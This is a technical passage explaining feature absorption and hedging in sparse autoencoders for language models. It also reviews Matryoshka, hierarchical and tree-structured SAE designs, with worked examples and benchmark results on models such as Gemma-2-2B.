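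Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used a standard sparsity penalty for both models and also trained TopK SAEs on Llama. They graphed the absorption rates but gave no overall percentage. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied a lot between letters, but had no obvious pattern across layers.

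The effect of sparsity matches the prediction from the two-feature example. The effect of width also makes sense, since a wider dictionary is more likely to have latents for individual words, and the latents that absorbed the letter were often of this kind. A narrow dictionary avoids some absorption because it lacks the child latents, but this makes hedging more likely.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true first letter and switching on one for a different letter. This often worked with the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined words where the answer changed completely with words where it didn't change at all. Absorption would explain some of the failures, because switching off the main latent for S does nothing on a word where it was already off.

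#### What the count misses

The measured rate is probably too low. The procedure misses a token if several latents share the absorbed direction, because no single one stands out. It also misses partial absorption, in which the main latent still fires weakly. Past layer 17 it cannot find absorption, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so changing latents at the word has little effect.

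Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that a wide range of values would work about equally well. They also describe a less compute-intensive alternative that replaces the third step with measuring the share of the probe's direction that each latent contributes. This would work at all layers and could count shared and partial absorption, but would not show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

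The experiment's use of first letters is a more basic limit. They are convenient because their labels are certain, but they form an unusual hierarchy in which nearly every child feature represents a single word. The theory applies equally to "animal" and "dog", but the experiment doesn't show how often SAEs absorb parent features that represent categories of meaning.

### Why the best dictionary contains no parent–child pairs

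The proof of absorption compares dictionaries within one chosen family, so it leaves open whether a dictionary outside that family might keep both latents and do better. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, answers this with a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. The theory assumes a penalty on total activation and decoder directions of length 1. It has no encoder and instead assumes that each input gets the best possible latent values.

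For two latents $d$ and $e$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their decoder directions, and let $u_e$ be the value of $e$ on an input divided by its average over all inputs. Then $1 - \cos\theta$ must lie in the range that $u_e$ covers when $d$ is off:

$$\min_{z_d = 0} u_e \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_d = 0} u_e$$

If a pair fails this test, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss. The full condition applies the same idea to all the other latents together, which is stricter than checking them one by one.

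In the faithful dictionary for animals and dogs, the dog latent is off whenever the animal latent is off, so both ends of the range are 0. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. But they are perpendicular, so the faithful dictionary doesn't meet the condition. The same argument rules out any strict parent and child latents with different directions, regardless of how the model arranges its features.

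The absorbed dictionary passes the test. Its directions are 45° apart, so $1 - \cos\theta = 0.29$. The dog latent fires at a constant strength on a tenth of inputs, so its scaled value is either 0 or 10 when the animal latent is off. The animal latent's scaled value is either 0 or 5 when the dog latent is off. In both cases, 0.29 lies between the two values.

The difference arises because a parent latent is on whenever its child is, so the SAE can always reduce the parent's value a little on those inputs and have the child make up the reduction. This is the small step in the earlier proof. If dogs sometimes appeared while the animal latent was off, there would be nothing to reduce on those inputs.

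Dorrell concludes that feature splitting and absorption are two ways to get latents that never fire together. Splitting replaces an "animal" latent with separate latents for dogs, cats and so on. Absorption keeps the animal latent, but it fires only for animals that have no latent of their own. A second condition, on what a dictionary leaves out of its reconstruction, leads to hedging. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the model keeps the two perpendicular.

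The theory also implies that splitting does not naturally stop at the model's own features. A single latent that points directly at an input can always replace two that fire together on it, with less total activation. With unlimited width, the best dictionary can give each input a single latent, shared only with inputs that lie in the same direction from the learned offset. This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that the latents of ever wider dictionaries come ever closer to the model's ideal set of fine features.

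#### The check on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with a sparsity penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and again none violated it. A partial search of groups of up to 100 latents also found no violations.

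Violations did appear when the same SAE was applied to activations it had not been trained on. It produced 22 violating pairs on layer 6 and 146 on layer 4, and also some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent that normally fires on French words in English sentences was active almost everywhere, so a latent for English grammar words such as "as" and "like" fired only when the French latent did. On the training data, the two had almost never fired together.

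The result fits the theory, but I think the support is weaker than it may seem from the 77 million pairs. A single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough for a pair to pass, so pairs that are hierarchical almost all the time can still pass. Even the lower cutoff leaves out rare latents, and latents for individual words, like the one for "short", are often rare. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so a dictionary that passes may not be optimal. Real SAEs also have encoders, which can stop them from reaching the optimum the theory describes.

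### What a missing parent latent means

A model may have a general concept of an animal even if its SAE has latents for dogs, cats and horses but none for animals. According to Dorrell's theory, an optimal dictionary has no strict parent–child pairs, whether or not the model has such features. A feature can also be present on an input where its parent latent stays off. The model had the S feature on "short" and used it, even though the S latent was off.

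A probe is a better test when labels are available. If a direction learned from some animals also identifies animals the probe was not trained on, the model has information that the SAE's latents may not show separately. Removing that direction and measuring the effect on the model's answers tests whether the model uses that information.

The problem also affects comparisons between layers. The design of a staircase SAE doesn't prevent a new latent from absorbing an old one. Suppose the first chunk has an animal latent and a later chunk adds one for dogs. The animal latent could then fire on dogs at early positions and go silent on them at later ones, even though the model carries the animal feature forward unchanged. In the SAE's latents, this would look as if the model had replaced a general feature with a more specific one.

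## Matryoshka SAEs: nested dictionaries that protect general features

An ordinary SAE can switch off its animal latent on dogs without losing accuracy, because the dog latent is always available to supply the animal direction. A Matryoshka SAE penalizes this during training. It has a single dictionary, but its loss also includes the error that remains when only the first few latents are available, so an early latent cannot depend on a later one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, which is named after Russian nesting dolls.

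### The nested loss

The researcher chooses a set $\mathcal{M}$ of dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < n$, where $n$ is the total number of latents. The encoder computes the latent values $z$ once, as usual. For each size $m$, the decoder then makes a separate reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, which form a prefix of the dictionary, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = W_{\text{dec}}[\,:,\ 1{:}m]\; z_{1:m} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

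$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(m)} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term is the usual additional loss for latents that never fire. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only $n$, the formula is the loss of an ordinary SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Latent 100 therefore affects all five errors, and latent 60,000 affects only the last.

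Joint first authors Noa Nabeshima and Bart Bussmann worked with different versions. Nabeshima's version randomly draws new prefix lengths for every training batch, favouring short ones, and always includes the full dictionary. The resulting order is gradual, with no boundaries between groups. The Gemma-2-2B experiments use the same five sizes throughout training. In a direct comparison, random lengths did about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on a few. Computing five errors instead of one made training about 50% slower.

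The two-feature example of animals and dogs shows what the nested loss changes. The activation vector is $p + c$ on 10% of inputs (dogs) and $p$ on 20% (other animals). Suppose the smallest prefix contains only the animal latent.

| Dictionary | Error, animal latent alone | Error, both latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Absorbed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

When only the animal latent is used to reconstruct a dog, the faithful version misses just the $c$ component, for a squared error of 1. The absorbed version doesn't fire on dogs, so it misses the whole vector, for a squared error of 2. Dogs make up a tenth of inputs, so absorption adds 0.1 to the loss.

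Absorption still reduces the number of active latents. If each active latent adds a penalty of $\lambda$ to both terms of the loss, the absorbed dictionary's penalty is $0.1\lambda$ lower in each, or $0.2\lambda$ lower in total. The faithful dictionary then has the lower total loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5, whereas in an ordinary SAE absorption lowers the loss for any positive $\lambda$.

The protection also works only between levels. If the animal and dog latents are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, so the incentive to absorb remains.

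### How the design differs from a staircase

Both designs use prefixes of one dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE applies every prefix to the same activation vector, while a staircase SAE applies each prefix to a different layer's vector. With two levels, the errors in the two losses are:

| Design | Smaller prefix | Larger prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, at one position | reconstructs $h$ | reconstructs $h$ |
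| Staircase, at positions 1 and 2 | reconstructs $h^1$ | reconstructs $h^2$ |

In a staircase, no error term measures how well chunk 1 alone reconstructs $h^2$. Suppose chunk 1 has the animal latent, with the absorbed encoder direction $p - c$, and chunk 2 has the dog latent. If the dog direction is already present at position 1, the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs there, no dog latent makes up for it, and the error rises by 0.1 as before. But if the model computes the dog feature between the two positions, every animal has the vector $p$ at position 1. The absorbed latent then reconstructs all animals perfectly at position 1, and its failure to fire on dogs at position 2 adds no error.

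A staircase therefore gives some accidental protection against absorption by features that were present earlier, but none against absorption by features the model has just computed, which the new chunks are supposed to hold.

Blocking the influence of later latents on earlier ones also has different effects in staircase and Matryoshka SAEs. In the detached staircase, later positions hardly used the earlier chunks. Bussmann and colleagues made the equivalent change to a Matryoshka SAE by stopping errors from larger prefixes from training the smaller ones. Absorption improved at low L0, but other measures got worse, including how well the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions. Both levels of a Matryoshka SAE reconstruct the same vector, so the inner latents can't be badly matched to the outer level's activations in the way that a staircase's early chunks can be to later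 positions.

### Toy data and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on toy data made from a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features. The ordinary SAE showed the usual absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents stayed on when a child was present, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features, with slight mixing between them.

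The same team then studied a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They trained ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on it. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The closest latent in the 1,000-latent SAE often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and also a female-names latent without these gaps.

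This is one hand-picked example, but it is useful because "female name" is a category of meaning, while most other evidence on absorption comes from the first letters of words.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For a larger test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with six other designs on SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests from Karvonen and colleagues (2025). Besides reconstruction and a version of the first-letter test, SAEBench includes the three kinds of test that Poduval and colleagues ran on ReSAEs: sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (removing one concept's latents) and spurious correlation removal. In the last, a classifier learns from biased data, such as examples where every nurse is female, and should identify professions better once the gender latents are removed.

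At an average of 40 active latents, the results compared with ordinary batch TopK SAEs were:

| Measure | Matryoshka | Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell sharply, while reconstruction worsened by only two percentage points. At higher L0, the small disadvantage in preserving the model's predictions disappeared.

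Matryoshka SAEs scored clearly higher than all six alternatives on both concept-removal tests. In sparse probing, they beat batch TopK at every sparsity level and scored highest of all the designs when few latents were active. Bussmann and colleagues showed these scores in graphs and did not list the numbers. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse.

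The latents in Matryoshka SAEs also shared less information. In SAEs with 36,864 latents, a second SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% for batch TopK SAEs. Under Leask and colleagues' interpretation of this kind of test, fewer of the Matryoshka latents are combinations of simpler ones.

The advantage did not appear in models trained only on chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against facts about the board. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the high-L0 result to the small activation vectors. Another possible explanation is that facts such as which piece is on which square form little hierarchy, so the nested loss has no general features to protect.

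### A test with known features

We have no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, and SAEBench scores vary a lot between training runs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children, at most one of which can be active at a time. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents to represent every feature.

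One metric is each latent's F1 score as a detector for the feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, peaking at about 0.88, despite their poor reconstruction. SAEs that used matching pursuit, a greedy selection method, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched features poorly. This supports the claim that reconstruction is a bad guide to whether latents match features.

Even so, linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The synthetic features are linear directions, which SAEs are designed to find, so the SAEs' lower scores can't be due to some other kind of feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the gap to the SAEs and their training. Part of it presumably comes from the narrow dictionaries, which they consider part of the problem to solve.

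### The cost is hedging

The main objection to Matryoshka SAEs is that their inner levels behave like narrow SAEs, which suffer from feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

The two-feature example can show how the trade depends on the weight of the inner error. Give the animal latent's solo error a weight of $\beta$ and the full dictionary's error a weight of 1. Leave out biases and sparsity penalties for now, and suppose the dog latent corrects whatever the animal latent gets wrong on dogs. If the animal latent tilts by an angle $\theta$ towards the dog direction, the loss is

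$$\beta\big[0.2 - 0.1(\cos 2\theta + \sin 2\theta)\big] + 0.2 \sin^2\theta$$

The bracket is the one-latent error from the hedging example. The other term is what the tilt costs the full dictionary on other animals, where the dog latent is off. The best tilt satisfies $\tan 2\theta = \beta/(1+\beta)$:

| Weight of the inner error, $\beta$ | Best tilt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 5.7° |
| 1 | 13.3° |
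| Very large | 22.5° |

With equal weights, the animal latent hedges less than it would in a one-latent SAE because the outer error partly corrects it. Lowering $\beta$ reduces this hedging further but weakens the protection against absorption. If each active latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ multiplies the whole inner term, the faithful dictionary has a lower loss than the absorbed one only when $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, which is about 0.11 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

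An absorption test would not detect this tilt, because the animal latent still fires on every dog. At 13.3°, its value is 1.20 on dogs and 0.97 on other animals. The absorption rate of 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B is therefore good evidence that the first-letter latents rarely fail to fire when they should, but it can't rule out that they also contain parts of more specific features.

#### How much hedging there is

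The direct measurements of hedging in language models come from ordinary SAEs, where hedging was far higher at 4,096 latents and below. The smallest level in the Gemma-2-2B experiments has 2,048 latents, so hedging is likely there too. These measurements don't establish how much, because an inner level, unlike a separate narrow SAE, trains together with the larger levels.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso directly observed hedging in Matryoshka SAEs on toy data. A parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children on 15% of those inputs. The SAE had four latents, and its inner level contained only the first. When the outer error could not influence that latent, its encoder picked up positive amounts of all three children. With no inner error term in the loss, the encoder picked up negative amounts, which is absorption.

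### Reweighting the levels

Hedging and absorption push the parent's encoder in opposite directions, so the same researchers proposed making them cancel out. Their "balance" Matryoshka SAE multiplies each level's error by a separate weight $\beta_m$. With $\beta = 0.25$ for the inner level, the toy SAE was nearly perfect.

However, no single weight works for every child. When the three children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was about 0.17. At that weight, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent slightly absorbed the parent feature. The toy SAEs started training from the correct solution, so these experiments show which dictionaries are stable but don't test whether training would find them from a random start.

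For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was that of the next larger level times a constant multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. With a multiplier of 0.75, the innermost level has a weight of $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$.

They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. A value of about 0.75 kept absorption low and gave better results than either extreme on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and the number of latents per first letter. But spurious correlation removal scores were better at higher multipliers. The researchers could not explain this, since spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are supposed to measure the same thing.

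Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried a different reweighting, in proportion to the number of latents each level adds. With three levels, the weights were 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This improved the language model's predictions but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, so they recommended equal weights. The two sets of results agree on spurious correlation removal but differ on the rest, possibly because the SAEs had different levels and the earlier comparison used 200 million training tokens instead of 500 million.

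Less hedging could explain the gains at 0.75, but lower inner weights also let training concentrate on the full dictionary, which is what the tests use. Measuring how much the early latents hedge at each multiplier would help separate these two explanations.

### Released SAEs that use the nested loss

At least one major public suite of SAEs now uses Matryoshka training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its technical paper mentions the Matryoshka training but doesn't give the level sizes or compare the SAEs with ones trained otherwise. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tests these SAEs, also describes them as having an additional Matryoshka loss.

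Google DeepMind's web page for the *Gemma Scope* suite presents Matryoshka training as a way to find more useful concepts and resolve flaws. But the technical paper lists as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

Gemma Scope 2 also penalizes latents that fire very often. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This could work against the nested loss, because no single latent could then cover a general feature present on 20% of tokens. The SAE would have to split the feature across several latents or leave part of it out.

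The suite's multi-layer models use the nested order in a way that resembles a staircase SAE. McDougall and colleagues initialized each one with prefixes of latents from SAEs at several layers. Their first attempt contained many near-duplicates from different layers. They fixed this by working from early layers to late ones and, for each latent they took, excluding the most similar latents in later layers. A staircase SAE is designed to avoid the same duplication during training.

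Chanin and colleagues released a smaller Matryoshka SAE, with about 32,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses it to study brain activity. *CFM* (2026) applies the method to features of image patches based on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. Its SAE has 8,192 latents, about 12 of which are active per patch.

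### Whether the order reflects a hierarchy in the model

Bussmann and colleagues describe their SAEs as organising features hierarchically, with general concepts in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the large. The loss has no term for generality. An early latent is useful if it removes a lot of squared error. A feature present on a fraction $q$ of inputs with strength $s$ accounts for about $q s^2$ of that error, so frequent and strong features come first.

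In a strict hierarchy, a parent is present at least as often as its child, so ordering features by frequency will tend to put parents first, but a strong child can come first instead. If the dog feature in the example had strength 3 instead of 1, the best single direction would be 67.5° from the animal direction and 22.5° from the dog direction. The first latent would be mostly a dog latent that responds weakly to other animals. The same problem arises in a theoretical argument about Matryoshka SAEs in *HiPACE* (2026), a paper on feature absorption, which has to assume that the smallest level aligns with the parent.

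The firing rates on Gemma-2-2B are consistent with latents being ordered by frequency. Bussmann and colleagues report the average number of active latents within each prefix of a 36,864-latent SAE, and the rates below are calculated from those rounded averages.

| Latents | Average number active | Firing rate per latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609 to 9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
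| 9,217 to 18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

The first 6% of the dictionary supplies about 69% of the active latents. General concepts would produce this pattern, but so would common features with no children, such as one for line breaks.

In its standard form, *SynthSAEBench* can't test whether parents come before children for reasons other than frequency and strength. Its parents are always at least as frequent as their children, and average feature strengths range only from 4 to 5, so it never includes a rare but strong child. A better test would use the same trees with weak parents and strong children. If the parents still came first, frequency and strength alone would not explain the order.

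The number of levels is not evidence of a hierarchy either, because the researcher chooses it. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten levels and chose five as a reasonable compromise between the scores.

There is better evidence that nested training keeps a general latent active on the special cases it should cover. The first-letter results and the female-names latent both show this, and the conclusion doesn't depend on what the order means. But a Matryoshka SAE does not record which latents belong together. It may have a latent for female names in its first group and one for Lily in its third, but nothing in the architecture connects them. Researchers have to find the connection afterwards by comparing when the two latents fire.

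## SAEs that link specific features to general ones

Unlike Matryoshka SAEs, some SAE designs build links between specific and general latents into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a general latent as its parent and can fire only when the parent does. These links make a large dictionary easier to browse, but they also make the hierarchy harder to interpret, because a latent that cannot fire without its parent will look like a special case of that parent, regardless of what the latent represents.

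### Tree-structured sparse coding

The idea is older than SAEs for language models. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged the items of a dictionary in a tree and let an item contribute to a reconstruction only if its parent did. Sparse coding has no encoder. It finds the values $z$ for each input $x$ by solving an optimisation problem, which in this case is

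$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} w_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum has one term for each node of the tree. In each term, $z_g$ contains the values of that node and all its descendants, and $w_g$ is a weight.

A penalty on the length of a group of values tends to set the whole group to zero. The only group that contains the root is the entire tree, so the penalty can set the root to zero only by setting everything below it to zero too.

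For example, take a tree with "animal" as the root and "dog" and "cat" as its children. With all weights equal to 1, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{z_{\text{animal}}^2 + z_{\text{dog}}^2 + z_{\text{cat}}^2} + |z_{\text{dog}}| + |z_{\text{cat}}|$$

If the three directions are perpendicular, one pass from the leaves to the root solves the problem. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pass moves the dog and cat matches towards zero by 0.5 and then shortens the vector of all three values by 0.5. An ordinary sparsity penalty would instead move each of the three matches towards zero by 0.5.

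| Matches (animal, dog, cat) | Values with ordinary penalty | Values with tree penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 2.0, 0.4) | (0, 1.5, 0) | (0.20, 1.01, 0) |
| (2.0, 0.4, 0.3) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) | (0, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the first row, the ordinary penalty leaves the dog feature on and the animal feature off, while the tree penalty keeps both on. In the last row, the evidence for a dog is weak, and the tree penalty switches every feature off.

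The tree penalty also changes the incentive for absorption. Suppose again that a dog's activation vector is $p + c$, where $p$ is the animal direction and $c$ is the dog direction, and that every dictionary direction has length 1. The table compares three dictionaries that all reconstruct this vector exactly.

| Direction of the dog latent | Animal value | Dog value | Ordinary penalty | Tree penalty |
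|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ (faithful) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.41 |
| Tilted 17° from $c$ towards $p$ | 0.69 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| Tilted 45° from $c$ towards $p$ (fully absorbed) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

Full absorption has the lowest ordinary penalty but the highest tree penalty. A little absorption still has a lower tree penalty than none, because the parent must be on but can be on at less than full strength.

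Jenatton and colleagues' method needs the tree's shape in advance, including how many children each node has and how deep the branches go, but it can still learn what each node represents during training.

### A small SAE under each general latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gave every latent of a TopK SAE a small SAE of its own. Their hierarchical SAE has two levels, with thousands of general latents at the top and a fixed set of 16 or 64 sublatents under each. It encodes a vector $x$ in four steps:

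1. The top-level encoder compares $x$ with all the general latents and keeps the best $K$. These are the parents for this input.
2. For each parent $j$, a matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ reduces $x$ to a short vector of 4 or 8 numbers.
3. The parent's small SAE compares the short vector with its sublatents and keeps only the best one.
4. A second matrix, $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$, converts the sublatent's contribution back to the full length.

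The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions from both levels:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big)$$

Here $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the parent's value and decoder direction. A small SAE runs only if its parent is among the top $K$, so a sublatent can never fire without its parent. This kind of routing comes from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts on each input.

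The design follows a geometric account of concepts by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus an offset for the breed. The offsets for different breeds lie in a low-dimensional space, so vectors with few dimensions might be enough for the sublatents.

The training loss includes the squared error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the squared error of the top level alone. Like the inner error of a Matryoshka SAE, the second term makes the general latents useful without their children. Muchane and colleagues also added a small sparsity penalty and a penalty that discourages general latents from responding to each other's decoder directions. Neither penalty made an obvious difference to interpretability in small tests, but the penalty on general latents' responses helped prevent latents that never fire.

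#### What the routing saves

Activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 numbers, so an encoder with 16,384 general latents needs about 37.7 million multiplications per token. With $K = 32$ and short vectors of 4 numbers, the second level adds 262,144 sublatents to the dictionary but only about 0.6 million multiplications, or 1.6%. The encoder of a flat SAE with the same total number of latents would need about 642 million, 17 times as many.

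The routing saves much less memory, because the model must store a pair of matrices for every parent, whether or not that parent fires. Muchane and colleagues report that a hierarchical SAE with 64 sublatents per parent reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE that takes four times as much compute to run. At that size, a parent and its small SAE together have about nine times as many weights as an ordinary latent. A hierarchical SAE with a quarter as many parents as the ordinary SAE has latents would therefore have about 2.3 times as many weights.

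It may also have twice as many active latents. With $K = 32$, up to 32 parents and 32 sublatents contribute to each reconstruction, while the ordinary SAE uses 32 latents. More active latents usually give a better fit, so some of the improvement would probably appear without any hierarchy. An ordinary SAE with $K = 64$ would be a better baseline.

#### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20, computed on Wikipedia articles in many languages. On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAE showed less absorption than the ordinary SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got wider.

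They also tested whether the latents depend on the language of the text. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and the researchers compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The published numbers count the latents that appear in only one of the two sets. Converted to the number of latents in common, three of the six pairs are:

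| Language pair | Shared latents, hierarchical SAE | Shared latents, ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.8 of 8 | 3.1 of 8 |
| English and German | 3.3 of 8 | 2.5 of 8 |
| French and Spanish | 5.1 of 8 | 4.4 of 8 |

The hierarchical SAE shared 0.7 to 0.9 more latents in each of the six pairs. This modest gain suggests that the general latents are less likely to be copies of one concept for different languages, but it provides little evidence about the sublatents.

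#### Children that do not fit

The evidence that the sublatents form a hierarchy of meaning consists of examples. A latent for airports had sublatents for airports in the United States, the word "airport" itself and the size of an airport. A latent for question words had sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". A latent for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area had a sublatent for Stanford.

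Parent and child features are related in different ways. "What" is a question word, divorce is a subtopic of marriage, and Stanford is part of the Bay Area. The routing requires only that the parent is active when the child is, so a child can be a subtopic, a part or a spelling variant, and the architecture treats them all the same way.

Other examples are hard to explain in any of these ways. Muchane and colleagues trained a smaller hierarchical SAE on Gemma-2-2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. For the word "Chicago", one of the active parent features responds most to "Chrom" and "Chrome". Its selected child responds to "Chromosome" and "browser", which fit the parent, but also to "thermo" and a Vietnamese word. The child's value on "Chicago" is almost exactly zero.

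A child feature can also be related to its parent but irrelevant to the input. A parent for large cities was strongly active on "Chicago", but its selected child, which responded to Madrid, Barcelona and Tucson, again had a value close to zero. By contrast, a parent for US states had a relevant child for Midwestern states, which was much more active.

The selection rule probably explains much of this. The small SAE always keeps its best sublatent, even when none of the 16 or 64 options fits well. Near-zero values do little harm to the reconstruction, but a selected sublatent may not be present, so researchers also need to check its value.

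#### The causal inner product

The unembedding experiments also depended on how the SAE measures similarity. The ordinary dot product can make two concepts look related merely because both vectors are long in the same high-variance direction. Earlier work by Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product, in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Muchane and colleagues implemented it by whitening the vectors, which rescales the space so that the variance is the same in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, then

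$$\tilde{x} = \Sigma^{-1/2}x, \qquad \tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{y} = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} y$$

For example, suppose the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no covariance. The vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have a dot product of 3. Whitening halves their first coordinates, which gives the perpendicular vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

Muchane and colleagues inspected examples and found that, without whitening, the latents for the unembedding vectors had no coherent meaning. However, for the main experiments at layer 20, they used the ordinary squared error and scaled each activation vector to length 1 without whitening it. The causal inner product therefore can't explain those results. We don't yet know whether it would improve them, but the researchers suggest that a different measure of error might help.

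### Tree SAEs and the problem of unrelated pairs

A hierarchical SAE has only two levels and gives every parent the same number of children. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) proposed a design that can have more levels and move children between parents during training. They also argued that researchers had been using too weak a test to identify parent and child features.

The usual test is activation coverage, the fraction of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

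$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{tokens where parent and child both fire}}{\text{tokens where the child fires}}$$

A strict parent and child have a coverage of 1, but two latents that are unrelated in meaning can too. One latent that Cao and colleagues examined fires mostly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Three of its apparent children had very high coverage. Two fired on more specific expressions of time, including "Monday", but the third fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those tokens.

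#### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, and $d_c^*$ is the true direction of the child's concept, the score is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\ d_c^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

The minimum ensures that a pair scores well only if both latents point towards the concept. Nobody knows $d_c^*$, so the researchers estimate it with a linear probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child fires. In their main test, a pair passes if both decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe. With 24,576 latents, a randomly chosen parent would almost never pass.

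In the example of animals and dogs, suppose the probe finds $p + c$, scaled to length 1. Its similarity is 0.71 with both the animal direction $p$ and the dog direction $c$, so the pair scores 0.71. Replacing the animal latent with an unrelated, perpendicular one lowers the score to zero.

However, a probe trained to separate dogs from everything else may not learn $p + c$. Representations of other animals also contain $p$, so the direction $c$ gives the widest margin. If the probe learned exactly $c$, the true parent would score zero. This doesn't always happen, since the parent for expressions of time ranked third for the Monday latent's probe. But the condition could reject some real pairs, and Cao and colleagues do not measure how many.

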